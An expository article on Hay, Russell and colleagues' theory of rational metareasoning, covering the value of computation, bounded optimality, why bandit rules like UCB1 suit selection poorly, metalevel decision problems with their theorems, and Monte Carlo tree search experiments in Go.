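# Selecting Computations: Hay and Russell's Theory of Rational Metareasoning

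## The problem of choosing what to compute before acting

Rational metareasoning is the study, within decision theory and artificial intelligence, of how an agent should choose its own computations. The question arises whenever an agent does not have enough time to work out the best action. For example, before each move, a Go program can play out possible continuations of the game. Each continuation gives some evidence about how good a move is, but the program has time for only a tiny fraction of them. Choosing a move is a decision at the object level, where actions have effects in the world. Choosing which continuation to play out next, or choosing to stop and move, is a decision at the metalevel.

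Classical game programs barely make the metalevel choice of what to compute. They search in a fixed order down to a depth limit and skip branches that cannot affect the result. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), a 2012 conference paper that went online later, points out that this is often wasteful, because the program searches deeply along unpromising lines and lines whose outcome is already predictable, when neither will help it pick a move. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind much of this work, observes that a chess player does not spend time on how to win after a good move and a stupid reply, because the opponent is unlikely to make that reply.

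### Computations valued like information

To choose among computations, an agent needs some measure of what each is worth. Ronald Howard provided that measure in 1966, when he worked out the value of information to someone making a decision. For example, a player might have to choose between move A, which wins half the time, and move B, whose win rate is equally likely to be 30% or 60%, for an average of 45%. Without more information, the player picks A and wins with probability 0.5. A player who could first learn B's true win rate would pick B if it were 60% and A otherwise, and would win with probability 0.55 on average. The difference of 0.05 is the value of perfect information. If B's higher possible win rate were 48% instead of 60%, the player would still be unsure about B, but the value of perfect information would be zero because A would be the better move either way.

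James Matheson applied the idea to computation in 1968. Running an analysis is like buying information, except that the agent already has the facts and spends effort only on working out what follows from them. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea that year as a way to control search in chess. He later called the ideal type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs," to distinguish it from type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory but ignores the time and effort of thinking.

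In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz explicitly defined the net value of a computation as the increase in object-level utility minus the utility lost to the additional computing. He had medical expert systems in mind, where the benefit of a better diagnosis has to outweigh the harm from the delay it causes, and perhaps also the disadvantage of reasoning that the physician cannot follow. A crude approximation can therefore be the rational choice even when an exact method exists, because the exact answer may arrive too late to be worth having.

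Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a working theory of search in the late 1980s and in a 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*. As Liu (1999) summarises it in *Rational Metareasoning*, they define the value of a computation S as U([S]) − U(α), where [S] is the situation the agent will be in after running S and α is the action that currently looks best. This is the utility the agent can expect if it computes first, minus the utility it can expect if it acts now. U([S]) already includes the loss from delay, since acting later is usually worth less. A computation is therefore not worthwhile if it loses more utility through delay than it gains, or if it has no chance of changing what the agent does.

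U([S]) depends on what the agent does after S, which may include more computing. A common simplification is to assume that the agent acts immediately. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first published in 1990) gives the resulting formula for a computation about a move other than the current favourite. The computation will produce a new estimate x for that move. If x is below α, here the value of the favourite, the agent keeps the favourite and gains nothing. If x is above α, the agent switches and gains x − α. The expected benefit is therefore the integral of p(x)(x − α) over all x above α, where p(x) is the probability density of the new estimate. In the example with moves A and B, this is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05, as before.

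The search program built on this formula repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net benefit. When no computation has a positive net benefit, it stops and plays the move that looks best. Russell tested it at the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method, with both programs using the same function to evaluate positions. Against alpha-beta searching six moves deep, it won six of eight games while examining 76,371 positions, compared with alpha-beta's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to tell much about playing strength, but the sixty-fold difference in positions examined is less likely to be due to chance.

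Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, already showed that the assumption of a single further computation before acting does not hold in general, because it often takes several computations to change a decision that none of them would change alone. Their own Othello program relied on the assumption and still beat alpha-beta soundly.

### Which ideal of rationality

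The work on search was part of a larger programme. Russell wanted a definition of intelligence that a real machine could satisfy, and he thought the usual one, choosing the action with the highest expected utility, did not meet that requirement. Russell and Subramanian set out the alternatives in their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because selecting an action requires computation, which takes time. Much of AI had settled for a weaker standard, which Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. A calculatively rational program eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started computing. In chess, such a program finds the best move but may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

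Metalevel rationality, which Good called Type II rationality, means that for each decision the agent carries out the best possible combination of computations and action, taking into account the time spent computing. Russell and Subramanian pointed out that this omits the time needed to select those computations, and that the metalevel problem is often harder than the object-level problem it was supposed to make manageable.

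Their own proposal, bounded optimality, optimises over programs instead of actions or computations. It assumes a fixed machine M, which can run only a finite set of programs, and a set of environments **E** with a probability for each. Running a program l on M in a given environment produces a history, and V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of these histories. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program maximises V(l, M, **E**) among the programs M can run. The history already includes the consequences of slow thinking, so no separate penalty is needed.

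A bounded-optimal program always exists, but it can be hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian had not identified such a program, but they could solve much smaller cases. For example, an agent might have three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is six seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs only the five-second procedure.

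In this hierarchy, *Selecting Computations* addresses metalevel rationality. Hay and colleagues ask for the best sequence of computations for a decision, but they don't count the computation needed to find that sequence, so an optimal solution to their problem is not yet a bounded-optimal program. Russell and Wefald had already formulated the problem as a sequence of decisions, but little was known about what its optimal solutions look like. Hay and colleagues add a mathematical analysis of those solutions.

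### Monte Carlo tree search

By 2012 another group of researchers had become very good at choosing computations without using this theory. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, estimates how good a move is by playing out the game many times with partly random moves and averaging the results. The program keeps a tree of the positions near the current one. Each simulation goes down the tree to its edge, continues to the end of the game, and updates the averages at every position it passed through. The metalevel decision is which branch to go down next.

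In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed choosing which moves to simulate with UCB1, a rule from the theory of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler faces several machines, or "arms", each with an unknown average payout, and wants to earn as much as possible over many plays. UCB1 always plays the arm with the highest score. An arm's score is its average payout so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln n / m), where n is the total number of plays and m is the number of plays of that arm. The bonus is large for arms that have been played only a few times, so an arm that starts badly still gets played again. Kocsis and Szepesvári's method, UCT, applies UCB1 at every position in the tree, treating each available move as an arm. UCT formed the core of MoGo, a very successful Go program.

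Suppose UCB1 is choosing between two arms, one that has averaged 0.6 over 900 trials and another that has averaged 0.3 over 100. Their scores are about 0.72 and 0.67, so UCB1 plays the first arm. If the averages hold steady, it will play that arm roughly a thousand more times before the second arm's slowly growing bonus gives it the higher score. This is sensible for a gambler, since each play of the second arm costs about 0.3 in lost winnings.

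### Why a simulation is not a bandit trial

Hay and colleagues say that UCB1 does not approximate the solution to any version of Russell and Wefald's metalevel problem, and the reason is the main idea of their paper. In a bandit problem, every trial is a real action with real consequences. In metareasoning, the trials are simulations, and the computing time a simulation takes usually has nothing to do with how good the simulated move is. Only the move the program finally plays earns a reward. Statisticians call this a selection problem and have studied it since the 1950s for tasks such as choosing among product batches after paying to sample them.

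Hay and colleagues credit two earlier papers with the same observation about UCT. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (2008, journal version 2011), Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz name UCT and MoGo as the starting point of their work and contrast two kinds of medical trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, the patients in the trial need to be cured, so every wrong treatment does harm. A company testing formulas for a skin cream can try bad ones freely, because only the cream it eventually sells matters. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos use the same contrast in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010) and design sampling rules for the skin-cream case.

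Bandit rules therefore explore poor-looking options too little. Bubeck and colleagues proved a precise form of this by relating two kinds of regret. Cumulative regret is the total reward lost during the trials by not always playing the best arm. Simple regret is the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm the agent finally recommends. Suppose a rule guarantees that its cumulative regret over n trials grows no faster than some function ε(n), up to a constant factor. Then for any three or more win-or-lose arms with different success rates, none of them certain to win, there is some ordering of the arms for which the expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2)·e^(−D·ε(n)), where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a constant. A tighter guarantee on cumulative regret means a smaller ε(n), which raises this minimum on simple regret.

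UCB1's cumulative regret grows like ln n, the best possible rate, so the formula implies that its simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of n. Dividing the trials equally among the arms makes simple regret shrink exponentially. The intuition behind the proof is that the best arm sometimes loses its first several trials, and a rule that then gives it only a logarithmic number of further trials leaves a fair probability that its record never recovers. Audibert and colleagues similarly found that the chance of a wrong pick falls exponentially only if the quantity under the square root in the bonus grows in proportion to n, whereas in UCB1 it grows only with ln n.

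These results concern large n and don't show that UCB1 is a bad way to choose. Tolpin and Shimony, who also co-wrote *Selecting Computations*, note in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) that in experiments UCB seems to reach lower simple regret than equal sampling, despite its weaker guarantee. Bubeck and colleagues found the same for small and moderate numbers of trials. Equal sampling wastes trials on clearly inferior arms, and its better rate makes up for this only after many trials. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that some other method beats UCB1 at selection, but it doesn't establish by how much at the sample sizes a Go program can reach.

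The other consequence concerns when to stop, and it doesn't require a large n. In the example of two arms with averages of 0.6 and 0.3, if the trials are simulated wins and losses, the gap is about six standard errors. Further simulation has almost no chance of changing the choice, so a player should stop and move. UCB1 has no stopping rule because its designers meant it for an endless run of trials, in which stopping would only mean giving up winnings. Go programmers had to add time management separately. Huang, Coulom and Lin report in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go* that few people had studied it, although it can have a very significant effect on playing strength.

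The work on simple regret also leaves this gap open. In Bubeck and colleagues' setting, a signal from the environment ends exploration, while Audibert and colleagues fix the number of trials in advance, so the agent doesn't decide how long to think in either case. Hay and colleagues instead attach a penalty to every computation. This gives the agent a reason to stop when no further computing is worth the penalty, and stopping becomes one more option to compare with the available computations.

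## Deliberation as a decision problem, and its optimal solution

Hay and colleagues first define a metalevel probability model, which describes what the agent could find out. It contains an unknown utility U_i for each arm i and a countable collection of computations, whose results the agent learns only by running them. The utilities and results have a joint probability distribution, so each result can change what the agent expects from the arms. For simplicity, they assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1.

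Their main example, the Bernoulli model, is a simplified version of a program that simulates games. Each arm i has a success rate Θ_i, and all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first. Each simulation of the arm succeeds with probability Θ_i. The utility U_i is 1 if the arm succeeds when the agent finally chooses it and 0 if it fails. After s successes and f failures, the estimated chance that the arm will succeed is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Three successes in four simulations give an estimate of 4/6, below the raw average of 3/4, because the uniform prior is equivalent to one extra success and one extra failure.

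### The metalevel decision problem

Adding a fixed cost c for every computation turns the model into a metalevel decision problem. This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices with uncertain results. It has these parts:

- A state is the list of results so far. In the Bernoulli model, the numbers of successes and failures for each arm are enough.
- In each state s, the agent either runs one of the available computations or stops.
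- Running a computation costs c and adds its result to the list. The probability of each result depends on the earlier results.
- When the agent stops, it takes the arm with the highest expected utility and receives that expected utility, written max μ_i(s).

Suppose move A has won three of four simulations and move B one of two. Stopping now means playing A, for an expected utility of 4/6, or about 0.67. Simulating B once more costs c and changes B's estimate from 1/2 to either 3/5 or 2/5, with equal probability.

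*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the same model as a test problem, calling it a metalevel MDP and setting a maximum number of steps, the last of which must be to stop. Hay and colleagues note that one can add such a limit by including the time or money spent so far in the state, but their theorems hold without one.

A metalevel policy π says what to do in every state. If N is the number of computations the agent ends up running and S_N is the state in which it stops, the policy's value is

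V^π(s) = E[max μ_i(S_N) − cN].

This is Theorem 4. The agent receives the expected utility of the arm it finally takes, minus c for each computation. Russell and Wefald's value of a computation becomes the value of running it in state s and then continuing optimally, minus max μ_i(s).

### How long an optimal policy computes

The Bernoulli model has infinitely many states because the agent can always run another simulation. By Theorem 5, an optimal policy's expected number of computations is still at most the value of perfect information divided by c.

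Hay and colleagues don't print a proof, but it is short. The optimal policy does at least as well as stopping immediately, which is worth max μ_i(s). Its final choice is on average no better than that of an agent who knows the true utilities, which is worth E[max U_i]. Therefore E[max U_i] − c·E[N] is at least max μ_i(s), and rearranging gives the theorem. A policy with an infinite expected number of computations has value minus infinity, so an optimal policy stops with probability one.

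A limit on the average still allows some very long runs. Hay and colleagues illustrate this in their Example 3, based on Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test. Arm 1 has a known success rate of 1/2, and arm 2 has a rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Simulating arm 1 is pointless because its rate is known. Each success of arm 2 doubles the odds that its rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them. After s successes and f failures, the odds are 2^(s − f), so they depend only on the lead, s − f. At leads of 0, 1 and 2, arm 2's estimated success rate is 0.5, 0.556 and 0.6.

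Suppose each simulation deducts 0.005 from the agent's utility. The optimal policy then samples arm 2 while the lead is −1, 0 or 1, and stops when it reaches 2 or −2. The agent takes arm 2 if the lead reaches 2, for an expected utility of 0.6, and arm 1 if it reaches −2, for 0.5. These outcomes are equally likely, so the final choice is worth 0.55 on average. The policy uses 3.6 simulations on average, which deducts 0.018 and leaves 0.532. Stopping at a lead of one in either direction would give 0.523, and waiting for a lead of three would give 0.530. The same policy is optimal for any deduction between about 0.0044 and 0.0085 per simulation. If the deduction is smaller than that, the agent should wait for a larger lead.

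If the lead is 0, the next two simulations return it to 0 when one succeeds and the other fails, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 whichever rate arm 2 has. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but their model gives 4/9, and the argument works with either number.) The agent needs more than ten simulations only if this happens five times in a row, which has probability (4/9)^5, or about 1.7%.

Theorem 5 gives a much looser limit in this example. Each arm succeeds half the time on average, so at least one of them succeeds with probability 0.75, and an agent that knew the outcomes in advance would pick a successful one. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.25, which limits the average number of simulations to 50. Much of that 0.25 comes from knowing how the final trial will turn out, which no simulation can reveal. If perfect information means knowing only the success rates, its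 value falls to 0.083 and the limit to 16.7. The proof still works with this smaller value, because simulations provide evidence only about the rates.

In Example 3, no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough, because successes and failures could keep alternating. Hay and colleagues' introductory statement that an optimal policy can "compute forever" is true only in this sense. The probability of continuing is multiplied by 4/9 with every two simulations, so an endless run has probability zero, which agrees with Theorem 5.

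The agent can spend more on deciding than the decision was worth. Seventeen simulations cost 0.085, more than the 0.083 that knowing the rates would have been worth at the start. The agent goes beyond sixteen about once in 650 runs. Continuing is still right each time, because the money already spent can't be recovered and a lead of 0 puts the agent back exactly where it started.

### The myopic policy and a fixed limit on samples

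For the Bernoulli model with uniform priors, by contrast, Hay and colleagues prove a fixed limit. They do so by studying the myopic policy, which assumes, as Russell and Wefald did, that at most one more computation will be done, and picks the better of stopping now and computing once before stopping.

The myopic policy tends to stop too early. In the example with moves A and B, one more simulation can raise B's estimate to no more than 0.6 or lower A's to no less than 0.57. Neither result would put B ahead, so the myopic policy stops however little computation a simulation takes, even though a few more wins for B could put it ahead.

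In deciding when to stop, the myopic policy can err only by stopping too early. By Theorem 7, if the myopic policy runs a computation in some state, the optimal policy runs one too. The myopic policy computes only when computing once and then stopping is better than stopping now, and in that case stopping now can't be optimal.

A result in the opposite direction, which would limit computing, requires an extra condition. A set of states is closed if no computation can take the agent out of it. By Theorem 9, if the myopic policy stops in every state of a closed set, the optimal policy does too. A plan that starts in the set and computes at most ten times can omit the tenth computation without loss, because in every state of the set, stopping immediately is at least as good as computing once more and then stopping. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth computation, the eighth, and so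 on until none are left. For plans of unlimited length, the argument also relies on the fact that cutting a plan off after many steps loses very little when it is unlikely to run that long.

Example 3 shows why Theorem 9 requires a closed set. At a lead of 1, the myopic policy stops because the next result would either confirm arm 2 or make the two arms equal, but the optimal policy continues at a cost of 0.005. The theorem doesn't apply because a failure would bring the lead back to 0, where even the myopic policy samples.

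Statisticians had long used the same idea for problems where the only choice is whether to continue. They call a problem monotone when the idea applies to it. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives conditions under which looking one step ahead is optimal for monotone problems, even with no limit on the number of steps. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) traces the method to papers by Chow and Robbins in 1961 and 1963.

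Theorem 10 applies this to a choice between an arm with a known success rate λ and an arm with a uniform prior. Suppose the agent has simulated the unknown arm n times and its estimated success rate is μ. With probability μ the next simulation succeeds and the estimate rises by (1 − μ)/(n + 3). Otherwise it falls by μ/(n + 3). The result is most useful when the arms are level, with μ = λ, because any movement then changes which arm is better. In that case a success gains (1 − λ)/(n + 3) and happens with probability λ, while a failure leaves the agent with the known arm and gains nothing. One more simulation is therefore worth at most

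λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3).

Once this is no larger than c, the myopic policy stops regardless of the earlier results. It also stops at every later point, because n can only grow, so these states form a closed set. By Theorem 9, the optimal policy stops there too. The optimal policy therefore takes at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 samples, rounded up to a whole number. Hay and colleagues cite Theorem 7 here, but that theorem only covers when the optimal policy continues.

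The limit is highest at λ = 1/2, where it equals 1/(4c) − 3. With c = 0.01, that is 22 samples. With the same c and λ = 0.9, the limit is only 6, because the unknown arm is less likely to turn out better.

A long tie gives the agent reason to stop here but not in Example 3, so only this problem has a fixed limit. In Example 3, arm 2's rate must be either 1/3 or 2/3, so 500 successes and 500 failures leave the agent as uncertain as it was at the start. With a uniform prior, the same record means the rate is almost certainly close to 1/2. The agent still doesn't know which arm is better, but it knows the difference is too small to matter.

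The limit also makes the optimal policy computable. With λ = 1/2 and c = 0.01, there are only 276 combinations of successes and failures. Working backwards from the states with 22 samples, where the agent stops, gives the best action in each earlier state. The calculation time grows with 1/c², so reducing c tenfold makes the calculation about a hundred times longer. Hay and colleagues recommend this method where each computation takes a lot of resources, as in large simulation experiments, or where the decision is critical. They say they can also prove a limit for several unknown arms, but they publish only the proof for one.

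### Why no fixed score per arm is enough

With many arms, the number of states grows quickly, so it would help to treat each arm separately. This is possible in ordinary bandit problems. John Gittins proved in 1979 that if the arms are independent and each later reward counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before, the agent can give each arm a score based only on that arm's own record and always play the arm with the highest score. This score is now called the Gittins index.

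*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the score by comparing an arm with a sure payment. Suppose the agent can continue with the arm or give it up for a payment α. It continues if α is low and takes the payment if α is high. The Gittins index is the value of α at which the two options are equally good.

Hay and colleagues show in Example 4 that no such score can work for metalevel decision problems in general. There are three options:

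- Arm 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, for an average of 0.
- Arm 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, for an average of 1.
- The third option has a known value λ.

The agent can learn either arm's exact value, but each observation reduces its utility by 0.2. It can also take either arm without observing it. The table shows the expected gain over stopping immediately, assuming the agent continues optimally after the first observation.

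| Known option λ | Gain from observing arm 1 first | Gain from observing arm 2 first | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | Observe arm 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Either |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.2 | Observe arm 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.075 | Stop |

Suppose λ is 0 and the agent observes arm 1 first. If arm 1 is worth 1.5, the agent takes it. Otherwise it takes arm 2 without observing it, because even arm 2's lower value, 0.25, beats the known option. The agent gets 1.5 in the first case and an average of 1 in the second, so its overall average is 1.25, or 1.05 after subtracting 0.2 for the observation. Stopping immediately would give 1, so observing arm 1 gains 0.05. Observing arm 2 is more useful when λ is 1, because an agent that finds the low value can take the known option instead.

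The order therefore changes at λ = 0.4, although arms 1 and 2 stay the same. A score based only on an arm's own record would be the same in every row of the table, so it would rank the two arms incorrectly for some values of λ.

The reason is that the agent can take an arm without observing it. Economists call the version of the problem without this option Pandora's box, after a 1979 paper by Martin Weitzman. The agent pays to open boxes and can keep the prize from one box it has opened. As in metareasoning, only the final choice earns a reward, yet Scully and Terenin show that the Gittins index gives an optimal policy. If v is the unknown prize in a box, the box's index is the value G at which the expected gain from opening it, E[max(v − G, 0)], equals the cost of opening it. In Example 4 this gives 1.1 for arm 1 and 1.35 for arm 2, so an agent that had to observe an arm before taking it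 would always observe arm 2 before arm 1. With λ at 0, this order would be worth 1.0125 and the other order 0.95. If the agent can take arm 2 unobserved, then observing arm 1 first lets it avoid the 0.2 cost of observing arm 2 half the time. This raises the value of that order from 0.95 to 1.05 and makes it the better one.

Scully and Terenin explain that the index works when the agent can do only one thing with each option, such as play an arm or open a box. If the agent can either open a box or take it unopened, the better choice may depend on the other boxes. For arm 2 on its own, the agent should take it unopened if the best alternative is worth less than 0.65, and open it if the alternative is worth between 0.65 and 1.35.

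This freedom also makes the optimal policy much harder to compute. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding it is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses boxes with different opening costs, while Hay and colleagues assign the same cost c to every computation. The result therefore applies directly to metareasoning only when computations differ in cost, as they often do in practice.

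The optimal policy still has a fairly simple form. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that some optimal policy uses only two fixed orders for opening the boxes and switches between them at most once. The agent starts with one order and, if it finds a high enough prize, opens the remaining boxes by their indices. If it never finds one, it eventually takes one particular box unopened. The hardness result rules out a fast exact method, unless such methods exist for the whole class, but both groups found methods that get as close to the optimal value as desired in polynomial time. The time grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks.

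### How a known option affects stopping

The known option can change which arm to observe first, but it can affect the decision to stop only in a restricted way. By Theorem 12, each state has an interval such that the agent should continue computing if λ is inside it and stop otherwise. If the interval isn't empty, it contains the highest expected utility among the other arms.

This happens because raising λ affects the values of stopping and continuing differently. Let m be the highest expected utility among the other arms. While λ is below m, raising it adds nothing to the value of stopping, since the agent would take the best other arm anyway. It may add to the value of continuing, because the agent could end up choosing the known option. Continuing therefore becomes more attractive until λ reaches m. Above m, each increase in λ adds its full amount to the value of stopping but at most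 that much to the value of continuing, since the agent might still choose something else. Continuing therefore becomes less attractive.

In Example 4, m is 1, and computing is indeed most valuable when λ is 1, where it gains 0.2. As λ rises further, the gain shrinks, reaching zero at 1.35, arm 2's index. From there on, the agent should take the known option. Computing in this example is worthwhile however low λ is, because the agent still gains by comparing arm 1 with arm 2 when the known option is very poor.

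## Approximate rules for choosing computations, and how they performed

An agent can compute the optimal policy when only one arm is unknown, but a Go program has dozens of moves to compare. For larger problems, Hay and colleagues propose two approximate rules, one for agents with a prior over the arms and one for agents without one. Both are meant to fix the myopic policy's tendency to stop too early.

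Suppose the agent knows that one arm is worth 0.7 and has never tried the other, whose success rate has a uniform prior. The untried arm's estimated value is 1/2. One success would raise it to 2/3, still below 0.7, so no single sample can change the choice. The myopic policy therefore takes the known arm even if the penalty for each sample is almost zero, although learning the other arm's exact rate would raise the expected value of the agent's choice by 0.045.

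A second success would raise the estimate to 3/4. Two successes in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the agent then gains 0.05. An agent that samples once, and again only after a success, therefore gains 0.0167 on average for an expected cost of 1.5c. This is worthwhile if c is below about 0.011. At c = 0.01, the agent does better by also taking a third sample after two successes. Stopping at the first failure or the third success is the optimal policy at that cost, with an expected gain of 0.0067 after costs.

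*MCTS Based on Simple Regret* points out that a single sample often looks worthless in tree search too, because its result usually lies within fixed limits.

### Planning about one arm at a time

The blinkered policy looks further ahead, but considers only plans that sample a single arm. For each arm, it finds the best such plan, which continues sampling for as long as the results justify it. It then takes the first step of the most valuable plan, or stops if no plan is better than stopping. It plans again after each result, so it can switch to another arm.

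The value it gives to a computation is at least the myopic value, because sampling once and then stopping is one of the plans it considers, and at most the optimal value, because the optimal policy can use any of these plans and many others.

The policy requires independent actions, meaning that the arms' utilities are independent and each computation gives evidence about only one arm. So while a plan samples one arm, the estimates of the others stay fixed, and only the highest of them matters. It acts as a known option. By Theorem 16, a problem with k arms splits into k small problems, each with one unknown arm and one known option. In the Bernoulli model, these are all the same problem with different values of the known option. Hay and colleagues solved it in advance for 129 values and interpolated between them, so this preparation takes no longer for a hundred arms than for two.

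The blinkered policy can still choose the wrong arm to sample, because it doesn't account for sampling one arm and then another. In Example 4, suppose the known option is worth 0.6. Observing arm 2 first gains 0.1 if the agent then observes arm 1 when arm 2 has its low value. The blinkered policy leaves out that second step, so it values observing arm 2 at −0.025 and observing arm 1 at 0.05. An agent following it observes arm 1 and gets half the available gain.

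Hay and colleagues compared the blinkered policy with other policies on problems with 25 Bernoulli arms, using 1,000 trials and a wide range of sampling costs. They measured regret as the best arm's utility minus the chosen arm's, plus the cost of all the samples. The blinkered policy did significantly better than the others. The myopic policy's regret levelled off because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice.

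Another policy, ESPb, did quite well. Its name suggests that it comes from *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures*, which derives the optimal procedure for comparing a known standard with one unknown alternative and uses heuristics to extend it to more alternatives. If so, ESPb relies on much the same simplification as the blinkered policy. It also approximates the agent's beliefs by normal distributions, which fit win-or-lose samples imperfectly.

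Hay and colleagues also tested UCB1 with two different stopping rules. It did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good one, so its poor performance is partly due to which arms it samples. However, the blinkered policy had the advantage of knowing the prior that generated the arms, which UCB1 doesn't use.

### A rule that needs no prior

A Go program usually has no prior for the win rates of its moves. For this case, Hay and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the value of sampling. They suppose the program uses all N remaining samples on one move and then picks the move with the highest average. The samples are useful only if they change the pick, so their value is at most the largest possible gain from a change multiplied by its probability.

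Consider an arm i that has averaged x_i over n_i samples, while the leading arm has averaged x_α. Even if all N new samples succeed, arm i's average can end up above x_α by at most N(1 − x_α)/(n_i + N). Hay and colleagues use the simpler and larger N(1 − x_α)/n_i. They limit the probability with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an average of bounded samples is likely to be from the true mean. Multiplying the two gives

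(2N(1 − x_α)/n_i) × e^(−1.37 (x_α − x_i)² n_i).

Sampling the leader is useful only if doing so brings its average below the runner-up's. The leader's limit therefore uses the runner-up's average in place of 1 − x_α, along with the leader's own number of samples and its gap to the runner-up. The rule samples whichever arm has the highest limit. Dividing each limit by N gives a limit per sample, and the program stops when no arm's limit per sample exceeds the cost c.

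In the earlier example, where one arm averaged 0.6 over 900 trials and the other 0.3 over 100, UCB1 kept sampling the leader. Under the new rule, the limit per sample is about 3.5 × 10^−8 for the trailing arm and less than 10^−50 for the leader. If the program continued, it would sample the trailing arm. With the threshold of 10^−6 that Hay and colleagues used in Go, it would stop, because both limits are below that threshold.

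An upper limit can be far above the true value, and the arm with the highest limit isn't necessarily the one most worth sampling. Hay and colleagues therefore tested the rule on 25 Bernoulli arms with rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran 10,000 trials, and each method had to spend a fixed budget of between 200 and 2,000 samples. UCB1 always did considerably worse than both the new rule and a version with tighter limits. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *VOI-aware MCTS*, found the same with 32 arms and between 32 and 1,024 samples. The methods didn't choose when to stop in these tests, so the whole advantage came from choosing better samples.

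But much simpler rules can also beat UCB1 at selection. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* describes two that don't estimate the value of a sample. The first, ½-greedy, gives half the samples to the current leader and divides the rest equally among the other arms. With 32 arms, the guaranteed rate at which its simple regret falls is about one and a half times that of equal sampling. The second keeps UCB1's score but replaces ln n with √n, so that rarely sampled arms get more trials. Both had lower regret than UCB in a test with 32 arms. UCB1 is thus a fairly weak baseline in this setting, and some of the improvement over it comes just from sampling the leader less often.

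### The Go experiment

A search tree poses a selection problem only at its root. Deeper in the tree, simulations serve to estimate a position's value, which depends mainly on the best moves available there, so it makes sense to simulate those moves more often, as UCB1 does. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* therefore proposes using a selection rule at the root and UCT below it. This combination beat plain UCT on artificial trees and mostly beat it on a standard sailing problem, where it was also less sensitive to the size of the exploration bonus. A rule based on rough estimates of the value of information did even better on the artificial trees.

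Hay and colleagues used the same division in Go, with their distribution-free rule at the root. They modified Pachi, a leading Go program at the time, and played the new version against Pachi's own UCT engine on a 9×9 board. They chose this engine, which wasn't Pachi's strongest, to avoid extra features that would obscure the effect of the root rule. They played 1,000 games at each setting, with budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 simulations per move.

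With a stopping threshold of 10^−6, the new version won 64% of its games at 10,000 simulations per move, and it was almost always better than UCT at the other budgets. With 1,000 games, chance could shift the win rate by about three percentage points either way. Hay and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing win rates at several values, so the best result probably overstates the advantage a little.

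The 64% reflects both how the new version chose simulations and its ability to stop early and save unused ones for the next move. UCT could also carry over unused simulations, but it kept Pachi's original stopping rule. Saving is useful because a simulation that can hardly affect the current move may be worth more on the next one. The effect was largest at medium budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when the budget was small, and extra simulations on the next move added little when it was large. Hay and colleagues say that stopping and saving substantially improved their rule's performance.

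Tolpin and Shimony ran a similar match on the 9×9 board but had both players use the same average number of simulations, which came closer to isolating the effect of how simulations are chosen. The value-based rule still beat UCT at most budgets, so choosing simulations well helps even when the total amount of search is the same.

Dividing time better between moves can also help a lot, even if the program chooses simulations the same way. Huang and colleagues tested this on the full 19×19 board with their program Erica, which had 40 seconds per game. When Erica spent a fixed fraction of its remaining time on each move, it won 43.2% of its games against the program GNU Go. Their best way of dividing the time raised this to 60%, with almost the same total time used per game (27.5 seconds instead of 27.2). The largest single improvement, from 47.4% to 54.6%, came from thinking longer when the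 most simulated move wasn't the one with the highest score, which is a rough test of whether more computation could change the move. These figures can't be subtracted from the 64% because the board and opponent were different, but they make it plausible that stopping early and saving time for later moves contributed much of it.

Pachi also keeps simulations from earlier moves when they are still relevant, so a simulation can help with later moves. The new rule ignores this benefit. When Hay and colleagues prevented both players from reusing simulations, the new version won even more often. They note that this restriction is somewhat unfair to Pachi, but it fits the theory, which assumes that a simulation is useful only for the current choice.

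### The value of computations deeper in the tree

Hay and colleagues had no rule better than UCT for positions below the root. The blinkered policy is hard to apply there because one computation in a tree can be relevant to several plans, though *Learning to select computations* suggests a recursive version for this case.

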